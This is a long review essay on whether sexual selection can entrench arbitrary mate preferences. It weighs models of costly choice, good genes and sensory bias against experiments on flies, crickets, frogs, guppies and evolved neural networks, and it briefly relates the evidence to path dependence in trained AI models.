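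Cycles appear in so many models that they are plausible, but this isn't evidence that any animal goes through them. Mead and Arnold say that someone would have to follow natural or experimental populations to see whether their ornaments rise and fall. Even if the ornaments do cycle, the preference for them may not. *Predation drives complex eco-evolutionary dynamics in sexually selected traits* (2023) describes a model in which displays cycle for thousands of time steps while the preference for them barely changes.

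### When choosing pays for itself

The drawbacks of choosing matter much less if the female also benefits from it. The simplest benefit is a direct one, such as a mate who feeds the chicks well or doesn't pass on parasites. *Sexual selection when the female directly benefits* (Price, Schluter and Heckman, 1993) models a population in which females cannot see a male's physical condition but can see an ornament that tends to be larger in males in good condition. In the model, condition is not heritable, so a choosy female gets no better genes for her young but does raise more of them.

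In this model, the preference and the ornament grow together until the harm that a larger ornament does to the brood cancels the benefit of a healthier father. A male paradise flycatcher, for instance, helps raise his young while carrying a tail up to two and a half times the length of his body. The ornament ends up well past the size at which males would be the best fathers. The average female can end up raising fewer young than before the preference evolved, because there are no more healthy males than before and all of them now carry larger ornaments. Any one female still does better by choosing.

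Price and colleagues also found that, at equilibrium, the ornament is often uncorrelated with how many young a male helps to produce, even though the preference evolved because males differed in that number. This makes useless preferences hard to identify in the field, since a biologist who counted chicks at that stage could easily conclude that the preference had never had a function.

### Good genes and the lek paradox

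In many species the male contributes only sperm. Males of some bird species gather at a display ground, called a lek, where females visit, compare them, mate and leave. In indicator models, or good-genes models, the male's ornament reveals heritable quality, so a female who chooses by it benefits by having healthier offspring of both sexes.

If females in every generation prefer the same males, the genes of those males tend to spread until males differ little from one another. Choosing then brings almost no benefit but still takes time and energy, so selection should remove it. Biologists call this problem the lek paradox. It applies to preferences that lead to attractive sons as much as to those that lead to healthy offspring, because both need males to differ genetically.

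The best-known explanation for why males keep differing, which Ryabko and colleagues trace to Rowe and Houle in 1996, is that an ornament's size depends on a male's general condition, which depends on a great many genes. Mutation damages some of these genes in every generation, so males never become alike. This explains variation in indicator ornaments better than in arbitrary ones, because when an arbitrary ornament doesn't depend on condition, only its own genes can supply the variation.

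It is less certain whether the benefit is large enough to offset the cost of choosing. Mead and Arnold review an argument by Kirkpatrick and Barton that good genes affect a preference only through a long chain, from the preference to the mate's ornament to the fitness of the young, so one weak link weakens the whole effect. On this view, even a modest direct cost could outweigh the benefit. Houle and Kondrashov replied that animals may evolve preferences specific enough to avoid the cost. Mead and Arnold also report a result that favours arbitrary ornaments. One indicator can block the evolution of others, so when birds on a lek have many ornaments, probably not all of them are indicators.

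Female choice can also persist if what females prefer keeps changing. In the simulations of Ryabko and colleagues, a male's ornament is a string of genes, typically a hundred, each in one of two states. Choosy females all observe the same random pattern in their environment and pick the male who most resembles it. Every so often the pattern changes, before all males match it, so there is always variation left to choose from. Choosing spread even when it killed more than 25 per cent of choosy females in each generation, and once established it persisted even when it killed more than 35 per cent.

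Ryabko and colleagues don't regard such costs as realistic, and they name no species that uses an outside signal in this way. In their model, a rule for following fashion lasts, though each particular taste is brief. A preference for whatever is rare might also keep a population varied. In *Evolution of frequency-dependent mate choice*, Kokko, Jennions and Houde found that the advantage of having attractive sons can strengthen such a preference.

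### Arbitrary ornaments alongside honest ones

Most of these models test whether one kind of ornament can evolve by itself. *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality* (Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones, 2022) simulates several kinds competing in one population of 1,000 animals. The size of some ornaments depends only on how much a male invests in growing them. For others, a male of higher quality (better at acquiring and using resources) grows a larger ornament from the same investment. Females can evolve a preference for large or small versions of any ornament.

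The simulation also treats costs differently from the equations above. A preference has no cost in itself, and only searching reduces a female's fecundity. If she inspects an average of m males beyond the first, her fecundity falls by a fraction km². Inspecting five extra males therefore lowers it by 0.25 per cent when k is 0.0001, and by 25 per cent when k is 0.01.

When all ten ornaments were arbitrary, females largely stopped searching once the search cost, k, rose above 0.0001, and the ornaments nearly disappeared. When all ten depended on quality, females kept searching at values of k as high as 0.01, about 100 times that threshold.

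The outcome changed when Henshaw and colleagues modeled five quality-dependent and five arbitrary ornaments together: both kinds became exaggerated. The quality-dependent ornaments made searching worthwhile, and a female who was already comparing males could also follow an arbitrary preference without extra effort. So good evidence that one part of the peacock's display signals health would not show that every part does.

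Chance played a large part in which ornaments these populations came to favour. While no male had a given ornament, selection did not act on preferences for it, and some populations drifted into strong preferences for ornaments that did not yet exist. If such an ornament then appeared, it could spread immediately. But females more often came to prefer ornaments that depended on a male's quality or stood out to their senses.

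Honesty only partly explained the success of the honest ornaments. Henshaw and colleagues traced the selection on a preference for a single quality-dependent ornament and found that the preference gave comparable advantages through attractive sons and through good genes.

The simulation probably overstates how well arbitrary ornaments do, because it lets only males grow them. In nature, most new ornaments probably appear in both sexes at first, so females also bear the burden of growing them. Henshaw and colleagues expect this burden to hinder ornaments most when their only benefit is attractive sons, since that benefit is too small to offset much of it.

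### Which kinds of arbitrariness are left

The models differ over which of the three meanings of "arbitrary" still applies to a preference once choosing has a price.

| Model | Arbitrary in content? | Arbitrary in outcome? | Does it harm the chooser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cost, nothing else | Yes | Yes, for thousands of generations | Slightly |
| Small cost and biased mutation | Yes | No | Slightly |
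| Endless cycles | Yes | Partly: the taste depends on the stage of the cycle | Yes, to a degree that varies over the cycle |
| Direct benefits (Price and colleagues) | No | Perhaps in which trait becomes the signal | No, though average fecundity can fall |
| Good genes alone | No | Perhaps in which trait becomes the signal | She pays, but better offspring repay her |
| Costly search (Henshaw and colleagues) | Yes, for some ornaments | Partly | Hardly, since other ornaments justify the search |
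| Moving fashion (Ryabko and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but no taste lasts | Severely, at the highest costs |

Arbitrary preferences survive most easily when choosing does little harm to the animal's fitness or brings some other benefit that offsets the harm. This is enough to support a weak version of the claim that selection can entrench preferences with no function. There is little support for a stronger version, in which a useless preference reduces the animal's fitness and still stays the same over time. In the only model here where a purely arbitrary preference greatly reduces fitness, the preference keeps changing.

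Arbitrary outcomes are more fragile when choosing is costly, and how long they last depends on quantities that are hard to measure. A population's preference can still reflect its starting point after thousands of generations if direct selection on the preference is weak enough, but stronger selection can erase that influence quickly. When Mead and Arnold reviewed the field in 2004, they found some studies of whether choosing is costly in insects and fish, but no measurements of how strongly selection acts directly on a preference.

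## What do breeding experiments and comparisons of species show?

Breeders can test a prediction of the Fisher process. If the genes for an ornament and the genes for liking it tend to occur in the same animals, then breeding for a different ornament should also change the preference, even though the breeders select only on the ornament.

In *Female choice response to artificial selection on an exaggerated male trait in a stalk-eyed fly* (1994), Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo describe breeding stalk-eyed flies for different eye spacing. These flies have eyes at the tips of long stalks, and females of the species studied normally prefer males with widely spaced eyes. In some lines, Wilkinson and Reillo bred only from males whose eyes were far apart for their body size, and in others only from males whose eyes were close together. After 13 generations, females in the narrow-eyed lines preferred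 narrow-eyed males, while females in the wide-eyed and unselected lines still preferred wide-eyed ones.

The females' preference changed even though nobody had selected on it, as Fisher's argument requires. But mate choice may not have created the link between the preference and the males' eye span. Female flies have eye stalks too, so breeding from males with narrow eye spans presumably also reduced the distance between their daughters' eyes. If that distance affects how a fly judges the width of another fly, the same genes could directly shape both ornament and preference. The two would then change together even in a population that had always mated at random.

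People often cite guppies alongside the flies, but the best-known guppy study is a comparison rather than an experiment. Anne Houde and John Endler reported in 1990 that, across wild populations in Trinidad, females tend to prefer orange more strongly where males have more of it. One would expect this pattern if ornament and preference had evolved jointly, but also if something else, such as the local water or predators, had set the preference and the males had evolved to suit it. Even in Lande's model, the ornament comes to match the preference when there is no genetic link between them.

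Matches like this are common. *Variation in signal–preference genetic correlations in Enchenopa treehoppers* notes that sexual traits are often what differs most between recently separated species, and that these traits often closely match local preferences. The study estimated the genetic correlation between signal and preference within two species of treehopper, small insects that court by vibrating plant stems, but the margins of error included zero. So a close match between traits and preferences across species is weak evidence that the Fisher process is at work within them.

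### How strong is the link in real animals?

Reviewers disagree about how often the link appears. Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, reports that a review of published studies by Fowler-Finn and Rodriguez (2016), *The causes of variation in the presence of genetic covariance*, found a detectable covariance in 63 per cent of 43 studies. Greenfield, Alem and colleagues (2014), in *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection*, found significant positive correlations in fewer than 20 per cent of species, and none in any thorough study that covered several subgroups of a species. Part of the gap may come from what each review counted, since counting studies that detected some covariance is a looser standard than counting species with a significant positive correlation.

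Roff gives 0.049 to 0.207 as the range of the correlations in the survey by Greenfield and colleagues. This looks like a margin of error around the pooled average, which Greenfield and colleagues describe as slightly positive. It is unlikely to be the spread of individual results, because single studies have reported values from strongly negative to nearly 1. If it is a margin of error, the average correlation is weak but probably not zero, and we can infer little from it about any particular species.

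A weak genetic correlation between preference and trait is consistent with the theory. When Roff and Fairbairn simulated females who could inspect only a few males each, the correlations that arose were also generally below 0.2. A runaway is still possible with a correlation that weak. In the worked example from Lande's model, a runaway needs a correlation of about 0.28, but if the genetic variance in preference were twice as large, 0.2 would be enough. Measuring only the correlation therefore can't show whether a population is moving toward a stable line or away from it.

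Weak correlations are also hard to measure. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 requires nearly 800 independent pairs of measurements, and the same chance of detecting one of 0.05 requires more than 3,000, even if both quantities are recorded without error. Genetic correlations are harder still to measure, because researchers have to infer them from resemblances between relatives. Sharma, Wilson and Hosken (2016), in *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection*, conclude that experiments have repeatedly failed to find the link almost certainly because they were too small. Hosken and Wilson (2019), in *The problem of measuring trait-preference correlations without disrupting them*, estimate that most published data sets are about a tenth of the size that may be needed.

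To estimate a genetic correlation, researchers usually assign females to males at random and then compare the offspring. Hosken and Wilson also point out that this method weakens any correlation that mate choice has created, because that link fades once mating is random.

Each generation of random pairing halves the link between genes on different chromosomes, but it barely weakens the link between genes so close together that shuffling separates them only once in a thousand times. Published estimates may therefore be too low, though Hosken and Wilson say they have little idea by how much. They suggest letting the animals choose their own mates and working out the family tree afterwards. Another option is to use lines that each descend from a single wild-caught female, since these preserve the combinations of genes found in nature.

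Studies of fruit flies disagree about whether the genotypes that produce attractive males also produce choosy females. *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences* found that they do in *Drosophila melanogaster*. *Hemiclonal analysis of interacting phenotypes in male and female Drosophila melanogaster* found the reverse in the same species, with a correlation of −0.84 across only 12 genotypes. The correlation weakened to −0.58 when the analysis included pairs that never mated. In a related species, *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons* reported correlations between 0.10 and 0.38, none significant.

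The two *melanogaster* results concern choosiness, which is how differently a female treats different males, so they may not bear on Fisher's argument in the way they appear to. His process requires a link between an ornament and a preference for that ornament, and a female can be very choosy without sharing other females' preferences.

### Crickets with and without a choice

Roff instead took mate choice away from some sand crickets (*Gryllus firmus*), a species whose males call to attract females, and left it to others. If mate choice alone maintains the link, the link should fade in a population where females cannot choose their mates. Roff started with 73 egg-carrying females caught near Jacksonville, Florida, of which 61 produced young.

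In each trial, two males sat in separate buckets at the ends of a T-shaped tube, and a female started from a third bucket at its base. She could hear the males but not see or touch them. Roff mated each female with the male she went to in two of the four lines, and with a randomly chosen male in the other two. From the second generation on, he ran 50 trials per line per generation.

For the first two generations, a female couldn't leave the first male's bucket that she entered, and the males that females ended up with called no more than the others, perhaps because the females had entered by chance. From the third generation, Roff let the females move back and forth between males, counted their visits with motion detectors, and treated the male each female visited most as her choice.

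Roff recorded 14 features of the males' song, including how long they called. In both lines where females had a choice, the chosen males called significantly longer than the rejected ones in every generation from the third to the eleventh. Selection on calling time averaged 0.23 standard deviations a generation, and about 29 per cent of the variation in calling time was heritable. Lande's equation predicts a rise of about 0.27 standard deviations over eight generations if nothing else interferes, but calling time did not measurably change.

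Roff's explanation is that many of the same genes affect several features of the song, so selection on one feature also changes the others. In his simulation of eight generations, direct selection raised calling time by 0.18 standard deviations and selection on linked features lowered it by 0.11. Nearly a third of the simulated populations ended up calling less than at the start.

This explanation is less certain than the result itself. In Roff's estimates, genes for long calling tend to occur with genes for loud songs and fast chirps, which females also favoured, so one would expect selection on those features to increase calling time. Putting his published averages into his formula gives an indirect effect of about +0.16, not −0.11. Perhaps the simulation included a step that the formula leaves out. Either way, calling time is heritable and females preferred males that called longer, yet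 it did not change over nine generations, which counts against the assumption that ornaments reliably follow preferences.

The preference for calling time also need not be a liking for long calls, since a male who calls for hours is easier to find. Most of the time only one of the two males was calling, and earlier work on the species found that females don't approach silent males but don't assess how long a male calls. When Roff looked only at pairs of males that had called for nearly equal times, calling time no longer predicted a female's visits. Females in those pairings responded to the structure of the song, especially the rate of chirps.

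At generation 11, Roff compared how strongly females in the two kinds of line responded to the males. The slopes in the table measure how much a male's share of a female's visits rose with his share of the trait. For calling time, a slope of 0.134 means a male who did all the calling got about 13 percentage points more of her visits than a male who did none.

| Song feature | Slope where females chose | Slope where mating was random | Change from generation 3 to 11 |
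|---|---|---|---|
| Calling time | 0.134 | 0.083 | None detected |
| Loudness | 0.156 | 0.081 | Up where females chose, down where mating was random |
| Chirp rate | 0.352 | 0.157 | Up in both |

Roff interprets the smaller slopes as a decline in preference under random mating. But he compares the lines with each other at the end of the experiment, which can't distinguish a fall in the random-mating lines from a rise in the others. Chance may also have had a larger effect than Roff allows. He puts the effective population size at 2,000, but that is the number of offspring. With about 50 pairs breeding in each line, the effective size, which determines the strength of genetic drift, is probably nearer 100 or 200. However, the two lines within each treatment never differed significantly, and strong drift might well have made them differ.

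The genetic correlations are the experiment's most interesting result for Fisher's argument, but also its least reliable. In generation 11, Roff bred from 181 males, usually with two or three females each, and compared the sons' song with the daughters' preferences. If mate choice alone had created the link between song and preference, ten rounds of random mating would have reduced it to about a thousandth of its original strength for genes on separate chromosomes. But the correlations averaged 0.30 higher in the randomly mated lines, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

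Roff concludes that the link between song and preference in these crickets comes partly from genes that affect both, which is called pleiotropy. Genes that sit very close together could have the same effect, but he thinks this is less likely because the species has so many chromosomes. Mate choice alone usually sustains too little covariance for a runaway when preferences vary little. If Roff is right, shared genes could make the covariance larger, and it would not need to be renewed in every generation.

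The estimates are not very reliable, however. Only two of the 14 correlations differed significantly from zero, and neither involved calling time, loudness or chirp rate. Several were exactly 1 or −1, the limits of the method. The estimate for chirp rate was −1 in the lines where females chose and 1 in the random lines, because the preference for it showed almost no heritable variation. Roff also had to define each female's preference by the song of whichever of two males she visited more, so the measure depended heavily on which males she happened to meet. Because the estimates are so noisy, failing to find a difference between them is only slight evidence that none exists.

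### Attractive sons or healthy offspring?

Fisher's argument also depends on attractiveness running in families, since a female can't have attractive sons unless they take after their father. Han, Robledo-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling mate choice evolution through indirect genetic effects*, looked for this in another cricket, *Gryllus bimaculatus*. They measured how long each female took to mount a male after he began to sing, and tested whether related males got similar responses. If the brothers and half-brothers of a quickly accepted male are also accepted quickly, attractiveness is heritable. This method doesn't require deciding in advance which trait makes a male attractive.

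Across 826 trials with 310 males and 747 females, male attractiveness, judged by how soon females mounted them, was heritable. So was female attractiveness, judged by how soon males began to sing to them. Males from families that were quick to start singing were also mounted sooner, with a genetic correlation of 0.99. Han and colleagues argue that this lays the groundwork for a runaway, but it is only half of what a runaway needs. They didn't calculate the correlation between attractiveness and the preference for it, and they didn't find a significant genetic contribution from the females to their own speed of mounting. Readiness to mate isn't the same as preference, but the result offers no sign of the heritable differences between females that Fisher's process requires.

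They did find that genes for attractive daughters tend to occur with genes for large testes in sons, which would help those sons compete after mating. The correlation was 0.67 with a standard error of 0.30, and they ran many tests without correcting for the number of tests. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"* (Prokop, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2012) pooled results from 90 studies of 55 species to see what the offspring of attractive males inherit. If females choose only for attractive sons, a male's attractiveness should predict his sons' attractiveness. If they choose for good genes, it should also predict how well his offspring survive, grow and reproduce.

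| Trait compared with male attractiveness | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| Ornaments and other sexually selected traits | 0.420 |
| Physiology, such as immunity and bodily condition | 0.400 |
| All "performance" traits (physiology, behaviour and adult size) | 0.277 |
| Survival, growth and reproduction | 0.006 |

On the study's scale, about 0.1 is a small effect and about 0.3 a medium one. The main result is the near-zero figure in the last row. For survival alone, an earlier meta-analysis by Anders Møller and Rauno Alatalo (1999) had found a weak positive relationship of 0.122, but the newer study's average was 0.06, with a margin of error that extended well below zero. Similarly, *An experimental test for indirect benefits in Drosophila melanogaster* found that descendants of male fruit flies that had succeeded in mating outperformed descendants of males that had failed, but almost entirely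 because the male descendants mated more.

The meta-analysis's data nevertheless don't fully support its title. Sons should resemble attractive fathers under the good-genes account too, because an ornament that signals heritable health has to be heritable itself. The large figure for ornaments therefore can't be used to distinguish between the two theories. It also can't be used to show that females benefit from being choosy, since attractive sons bring a female no extra grandchildren on Lande's line of equilibria.

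Prokop and colleagues interpret the missing survival benefit cautiously. Of the 49 studies that measured survival, growth or reproduction, 36 took place in laboratories, where food is plentiful and predators are absent. Genes that protect an animal from starvation or disease may make little difference there. The positive result for immunity and condition fits good-genes theory, but only 11 studies contributed to it. Also, in many species a female invests more in her young when their father is attractive, so his offspring may do well because of her effort rather than his genes. Only two studies of sons' attractiveness had ruled this out.

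Several conditions must also hold before good genes can favour a preference, and *The Intersexual Genetic Correlation for Lifetime Fitness in the Wild* lists three. Females must be reasonably accurate at picking males with high-fitness genes, males must differ in those genes, and genes that make a good son must also make a good daughter. *Selection in males purges the mutation load on female fitness* finds evidence in a seed beetle that some of these conditions hold, since males with fewer harmful mutations carry genes that also benefit females. But it describes the direct evidence for good-genes selection as scant.

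Perhaps neither theory explains most mate choice. *Explaining sex* cites a review of 95 studies on 50 bird species that found little or no support for genetic benefits of any type, including attractive sons. It proposes instead that females choose whichever mate helps them raise the most young, regardless of his genes. This can hardly explain choice in species where males contribute only sperm, but it is a third possibility, so evidence against good genes isn't automatically evidence for Fisher.

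### Should an arbitrary taste be the default explanation?

Because the measurements are so uncertain, biologists' conclusions depend heavily on what they assume by default. In 1990 Alan Grafen called it "methodologically wicked" to believe in Fisher's process as an explanation of sexual selection without abundant proof. Twenty years later, Richard Prum argued almost the opposite, that the process Lande and Kirkpatrick modelled is the null model of mate choice, the one to hold until evidence rules it out.

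Prum's case rests on what each theory assumes. Lande's model needs heritable variation in an ornament, heritable variation in the preference for it, and females who act on their preferences, as does any theory of evolving mate choice. The good-genes account also assumes that the ornament reveals quality and that choosing by quality is advantageous. A researcher who claims that these extra conditions hold should have to show it, just as a geneticist who claims that selection changed a gene's frequency should first rule out chance.

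He also reasonably objects to how biologists respond to negative results. If a bird's song doesn't predict its parasite load, they usually test whether it predicts immune response, then diet as a chick, then some other measure of quality. There is always another measure to try, so without a null model, no number of failures would lead anyone to conclude that the song means nothing. A null model gives repeated failures a natural interpretation, which is that females like the song and their preference has no further purpose.

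The manakins, small fruit-eating birds of the American tropics that Prum has studied for much of his career, are the best illustration. In most species the male gives the female nothing but sperm, and she raises the young alone. Yet the displays differ widely between species. The male red-capped manakin slides backwards along a branch. White-bearded manakins clear patches of forest floor and leap between saplings, snapping their wings. In the long-tailed manakin, two males leapfrog in front of a female. The club-winged manakin rubs its wing feathers together to produce a note like a violin's.

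If females chose mates only for their health, it is hard to see why closely related birds with similar diets and habitats would need such different ways to judge it. Preferences that drift along Lande's line of equilibria would produce this variety without any further cause. Prum also thinks beauty has harmed the club-winged manakin. Its wing bones are unusually thick, and females have modified bones as well, although they never play the note. He infers the harm from anatomy rather than from measurements of how well the birds fly or survive.

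Critics can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the null model is the safe assumption. A null model is useful when one can say what evidence would reject it. Testing Lande's version requires knowing how strongly selection acts on the preference itself, how much females differ genetically in what they like, and how tightly preference and ornament are linked. Mead and Arnold found no measurements of selection on the preference, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that existing data make it difficult to test the genetic link decisively. The null model may therefore remain unrejected only because nobody has collected enough data.

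Lande's model is also an odd null model because it depends on a very specific assumption. Its line of equilibria exists only if being choosy does not reduce a female's survival or fertility. This is the simplest assumption, but it is still an empirical claim about real animals. The model also predicts that ornament and preference will be genetically correlated, whereas the usual statistical null hypothesis is that the correlation is zero, and most studies have failed to reject that hypothesis. Hosken and Wilson, who accept Prum's description of the model as a null model, say that if the correlation turned out not to exist, biologists would arguably need to rethink evolution by sexual selection altogether.

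Fry (2022), in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference*, argues that theory can't show that attractive sons or good genes matter too little to influence a preference. He thinks the mathematics doesn't support the widely repeated claim that genetic benefits are generally too weak to compete with direct effects on females, and that the balance between them has to be measured case by case. This removes one objection to Prum's view, but it also means that his view can't be accepted by default.

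Some ornaments do carry information. The pooled effect of 0.400 for immunity and condition is about as large as the one for ornaments, although it comes from far fewer studies. The manakins also support Prum's view less well than they seem to. Julia Barske and colleagues reported in 2011 that female golden-collared manakins prefer males who perform their acrobatics slightly faster, and a weak or sick bird would find speed hard to fake. Different species could test the same vigour with different dances. The variety of dances would then be evidence that the form of the dance was arbitrary, even though the quality it tested was not.

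Prum can reply with Rodríguez's point that an elaborate display may come to reflect a male's condition even if females first liked it for no reason. This is a fair point about how the preference began, but it explains the present preference less well. Once the dance separates healthy males from sick ones, females who attend to it may have healthier young, and selection could maintain a preference that began as an accident.

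The null model is probably most useful for stopping researchers from assuming that every ornament conveys information. It is much less useful as a premise in an argument from peahens to other optimized systems. That argument requires cases in which selection actually entrenched a purposeless preference, and the null model can't supply them because it is only a rule about where the burden of proof lies.

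## Where do preferences start, and how much does history decide?

Fisher's process amplifies an existing preference, and Lande's equations take that initial preference as given. Fisher supposed that it began because it was useful, but it could also have arisen by genetic drift.

Another possible source is sensory bias, a response that females already have for reasons unrelated to mating. Female water mites of the species *Neumania papillator*, for instance, hunt by feeling for the vibrations of small prey. Heather Proctor found in the early 1990s that courting males make similar vibrations by trembling their legs, and that females often seize them as if they were food. If preferences can start like this, some females should like ornaments that males of their species have never had.

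### Ornaments that no male has

Male swordtails, small freshwater fish of the genus *Xiphophorus*, have a long, pointed extension on the lower edge of the tail fin. Platyfish belong to the same genus but have no sword. In 1990 Alexandra Basolo reported that when she attached artificial swords to male platyfish, females preferred them to males without swords. This suggests that the preference is older than the sword, if the ancestors of platyfish never had one. Four years later, Axel Meyer and colleagues published a DNA family tree on which the sword had appeared and disappeared more than once, so platyfish might have lost the sword and kept the preference. Basolo then tested *Priapella olmecae*, a fish from a related genus with no swords, and found that its females also preferred males with artificial swords.

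Female swordtails may be responding to a male's total length rather than to the sword itself. In 1998 Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans showed females videos of males, and a male with a sword attracted them no more than a swordless male enlarged to the same total length.

In experiments published in 1998, Nancy Burley and Richard Symanski put small artificial crests on zebra finches and long-tailed finches, two Australian grassfinches that have no natural crests. Females of both species preferred males with white crests, but did not favour red or green ones. Novelty alone doesn't seem to explain this preference, since all three colours were new to them. The experiment doesn't explain why white appealed to them, but it suggests that a preference can exist for a long time without producing an ornament if no male happens to grow one.

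For years the túngara frog was one of the most convincing cases. Males of this species, *Engystomops pustulosus*, call with a whine and can add short notes called chucks, and females prefer the calls with chucks. Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand played recordings to females of a related species, *E. coloradorum*, whose males never make chucks. The females preferred their own males' whine when it had three *E. pustulosus* chucks on the end. Ryan and Rand concluded that the preference came from a common ancestor that lived before any male made the sound.

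Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, repeated the test with one chuck instead of three and added two more species whose males do not make chucks. He placed each female under a funnel in a dark, padded chamber, midway between two speakers that played the calls alternately. After three minutes he lifted the funnel and counted a choice when she came within 10 centimetres of a speaker. The table combines his three species with earlier results from five other species or populations.

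| Frog | Do males make chucks? | Females that chose the call with a chuck |
|---|---|---|
| *E. pustulosus* | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 (86%) |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Unnamed *Engystomops* species | No | 6 of 19 (32%) |
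| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Females clearly preferred chucks only in species whose males make them, and female *E. randi* significantly preferred the plain whine. Ron concluded that the chuck and the preference for it had evolved together, as either Fisher's process or good genes would predict. He suspects that the females Ryan and Rand tested were responding to the amount of sound. Adding three chucks to an *E. coloradorum* call nearly doubles its energy, and frogs tend to prefer more energetic calls.

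Ron's own evidence is not conclusive, though. With 20 females, a test like his would miss a true preference of 70 per cent more often than not. He had preference data for only about half the species, and when he filled in the missing data at random, he could no longer tell whether the common ancestor had liked chucks. Females in the two *E. petersi* populations without chucks also tended to prefer them, with 26 of 40 choosing the longer call, so the preference could be older than the sound on that branch.

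The physical explanation for the preference is also in doubt. A frog's inner ear has one organ for low frequencies and another for high ones, and biologists had proposed that females like the whine and chuck together because the combination stimulates both. But Ron found that the plain calls of most species contain proportionally more high-frequency energy than the túngara frog's call does even with its chuck. According to *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation*, females also like an artificial chuck that contains only low frequencies. The same study examined eleven brain regions that respond to calls, and none responded more to the preferred call, although half an hour of playback may have pushed the response to both calls to its maximum.

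### Guppies and orange fruit

A preference that is older than the ornament isn't necessarily a by-product. Females of an ancestral species may have evolved it because it led them to better mates. Rebecca Fuller, David Houle and Joseph Travis therefore called for stricter tests in 2005. They argued that researchers who name sensory bias as the cause must show that the mate preference shares genes with some other behaviour, that selection has acted on that behaviour, and that this selection explains the preference better than any advantage in mating does.

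Guppies come closer than most animals to passing this test. In *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference*, Rodd, Hughes and colleagues (2002) observed that guppies in Trinidad rush to eat the orange fruit of the cabrehash tree when it falls into their pools. Female guppies generally prefer males with larger and more intensely orange spots, so the researchers wondered whether this preference came from an attraction to orange food. They placed painted discs at eight sites, one at a time, and watched each for five minutes. Adult females pecked orange discs 117 times and red ones 68 times, but black, green and yellow discs only 13 times combined. Adult males directed 88 of their 91 pecks at orange or red discs, which is hard to explain as a side effect of choosing orange mates.

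Rodd and colleagues then bred guppies from six populations in the laboratory and raised them mainly on brown food. In populations where females pecked more at orange discs, they also responded more to courtship by males with stronger orange colouring. The correlation was 0.97, so pecking accounted for 94 per cent of the variation between populations in mate preference.

That figure rests on very little data. Rodd and colleagues had two populations from each of three rivers, and they measured each population against its river's average. If one population is above the average, the other must be below it by the same amount, so the six points amount to three independent comparisons. With three comparisons, the correlation for females is still barely significant by the usual standard, but the correlation between males' pecking and females' preference (0.86) is not.

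The first of the three tests has some support, since Grether, Kolluru and colleagues (2005), in *Carotenoid availability affects the development of a colour-based mate preference*, describe the mate preference and the attraction to orange objects as genetically linked. The second test is harder to meet, because Rodd and colleagues did not measure selection on feeding but inferred it from the guppies' appetite for a rare fruit. The third is harder still. Males make their orange colour from carotenoids, pigments from their food, and parasites dull the colour, so a female may learn something useful about a male from it. Grether and colleagues also found that the preference changes with the supply of carotenoids, as they expected if its benefits in mating shape it. The preference may therefore have begun with fruit and still be useful now.

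Females from one stream, Tripp Trace, are strongly attracted to orange objects but apparently don't prefer orange males. Rodd and colleagues take this as a sign that the attraction to food came first. The finding also suggests that one response can exist without the other.

The equation for a costly preference helps to explain how. Let *s* be the strength of selection on the response to orange food, and *C* the genetic covariance between that response and the mate preference. The average preference then changes each generation by

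Δy = ½(Bβ − Hcy) + Cs

The last term has no factor of one-half because both sexes eat. While the fish are adapting to the fruit, this term shifts the mate preference along with the response to food. Even a small shift can matter. In the worked example with B = 0.01 and no cost of choosing, a preference of 0.05 acquired this way would lead to an ornament of 2.5.

Once the response to food reaches its best level, *s* falls to about zero and no longer supports the mate preference. If choosing lowers fitness at all, the preference then slowly erodes, unless exactly the same genes control both responses. In this model, sensory bias helps determine where a preference starts but has much less influence on where it ends.

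### Artificial females

Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of a frog's hearing, but they can evolve artificial neural networks, which are sets of simple units that pass signals to one another through connections of adjustable strength. In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Enquist and Arak (1993) used such a network to represent a female bird. According to Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the input represented a male with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response. A procedure that mimicked natural selection favoured networks that recognised the right males.

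Enquist and Arak then tested the networks on males unlike those they had evolved to recognise. Some exaggerated males produced a stronger response than the normal ones, although nothing had selected for this preference. They argued that such biases are inevitable in any recognition mechanism and may be enough to explain exaggerated ornaments.

Suppose, for example, that a female has to accept males with 10-centimetre tails and reject males with 6-centimetre tails. She would make no mistakes if she accepted every tail longer than 8 centimetres, or if her interest kept rising with length. Both rules work perfectly until a male with a 15-centimetre tail appears. He would do well under either rule, and under the second she would prefer him to males with 10-centimetre tails. Similarly, animals trained to respond to one stimulus and not to another often respond most strongly to something slightly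 beyond the rewarded stimulus, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this effect peak shift.

Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that networks this simple are poor models of animals. Some bias may be inevitable, but the argument doesn't establish which one. If the males that females had to avoid had longer tails, the same reasoning would predict a preference for very short tails. A wild female also has to tell males apart from many other things, including predators, and each of these could rule out some responses open to a simulated female.

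Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan (1998), in *Neural networks predict response biases of female túngara frogs*, evolved networks to recognise the túngara frog's call and found that their responses to unfamiliar calls predicted those of real females. Phelps and Ryan (2000), in *History influences signal recognition*, then gave networks different histories. Some had to recognise a series of calls that the frog's ancestors might have made before they reached the modern call, and others reached it by different routes. All of them came to recognise the modern call equally well, but their responses to new sounds differed. The networks whose histories were closest to the one Phelps and Ryan had inferred for the frog best predicted how females behaved.

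This is good evidence that selection by the same final criterion can leave different preferences. The argument about AI depends on finding this kind of path dependence in trained models. However, the differences appeared only in responses to calls outside the final task. If males began to make those calls, selection would act on the responses again, and the differences left by history might not last.

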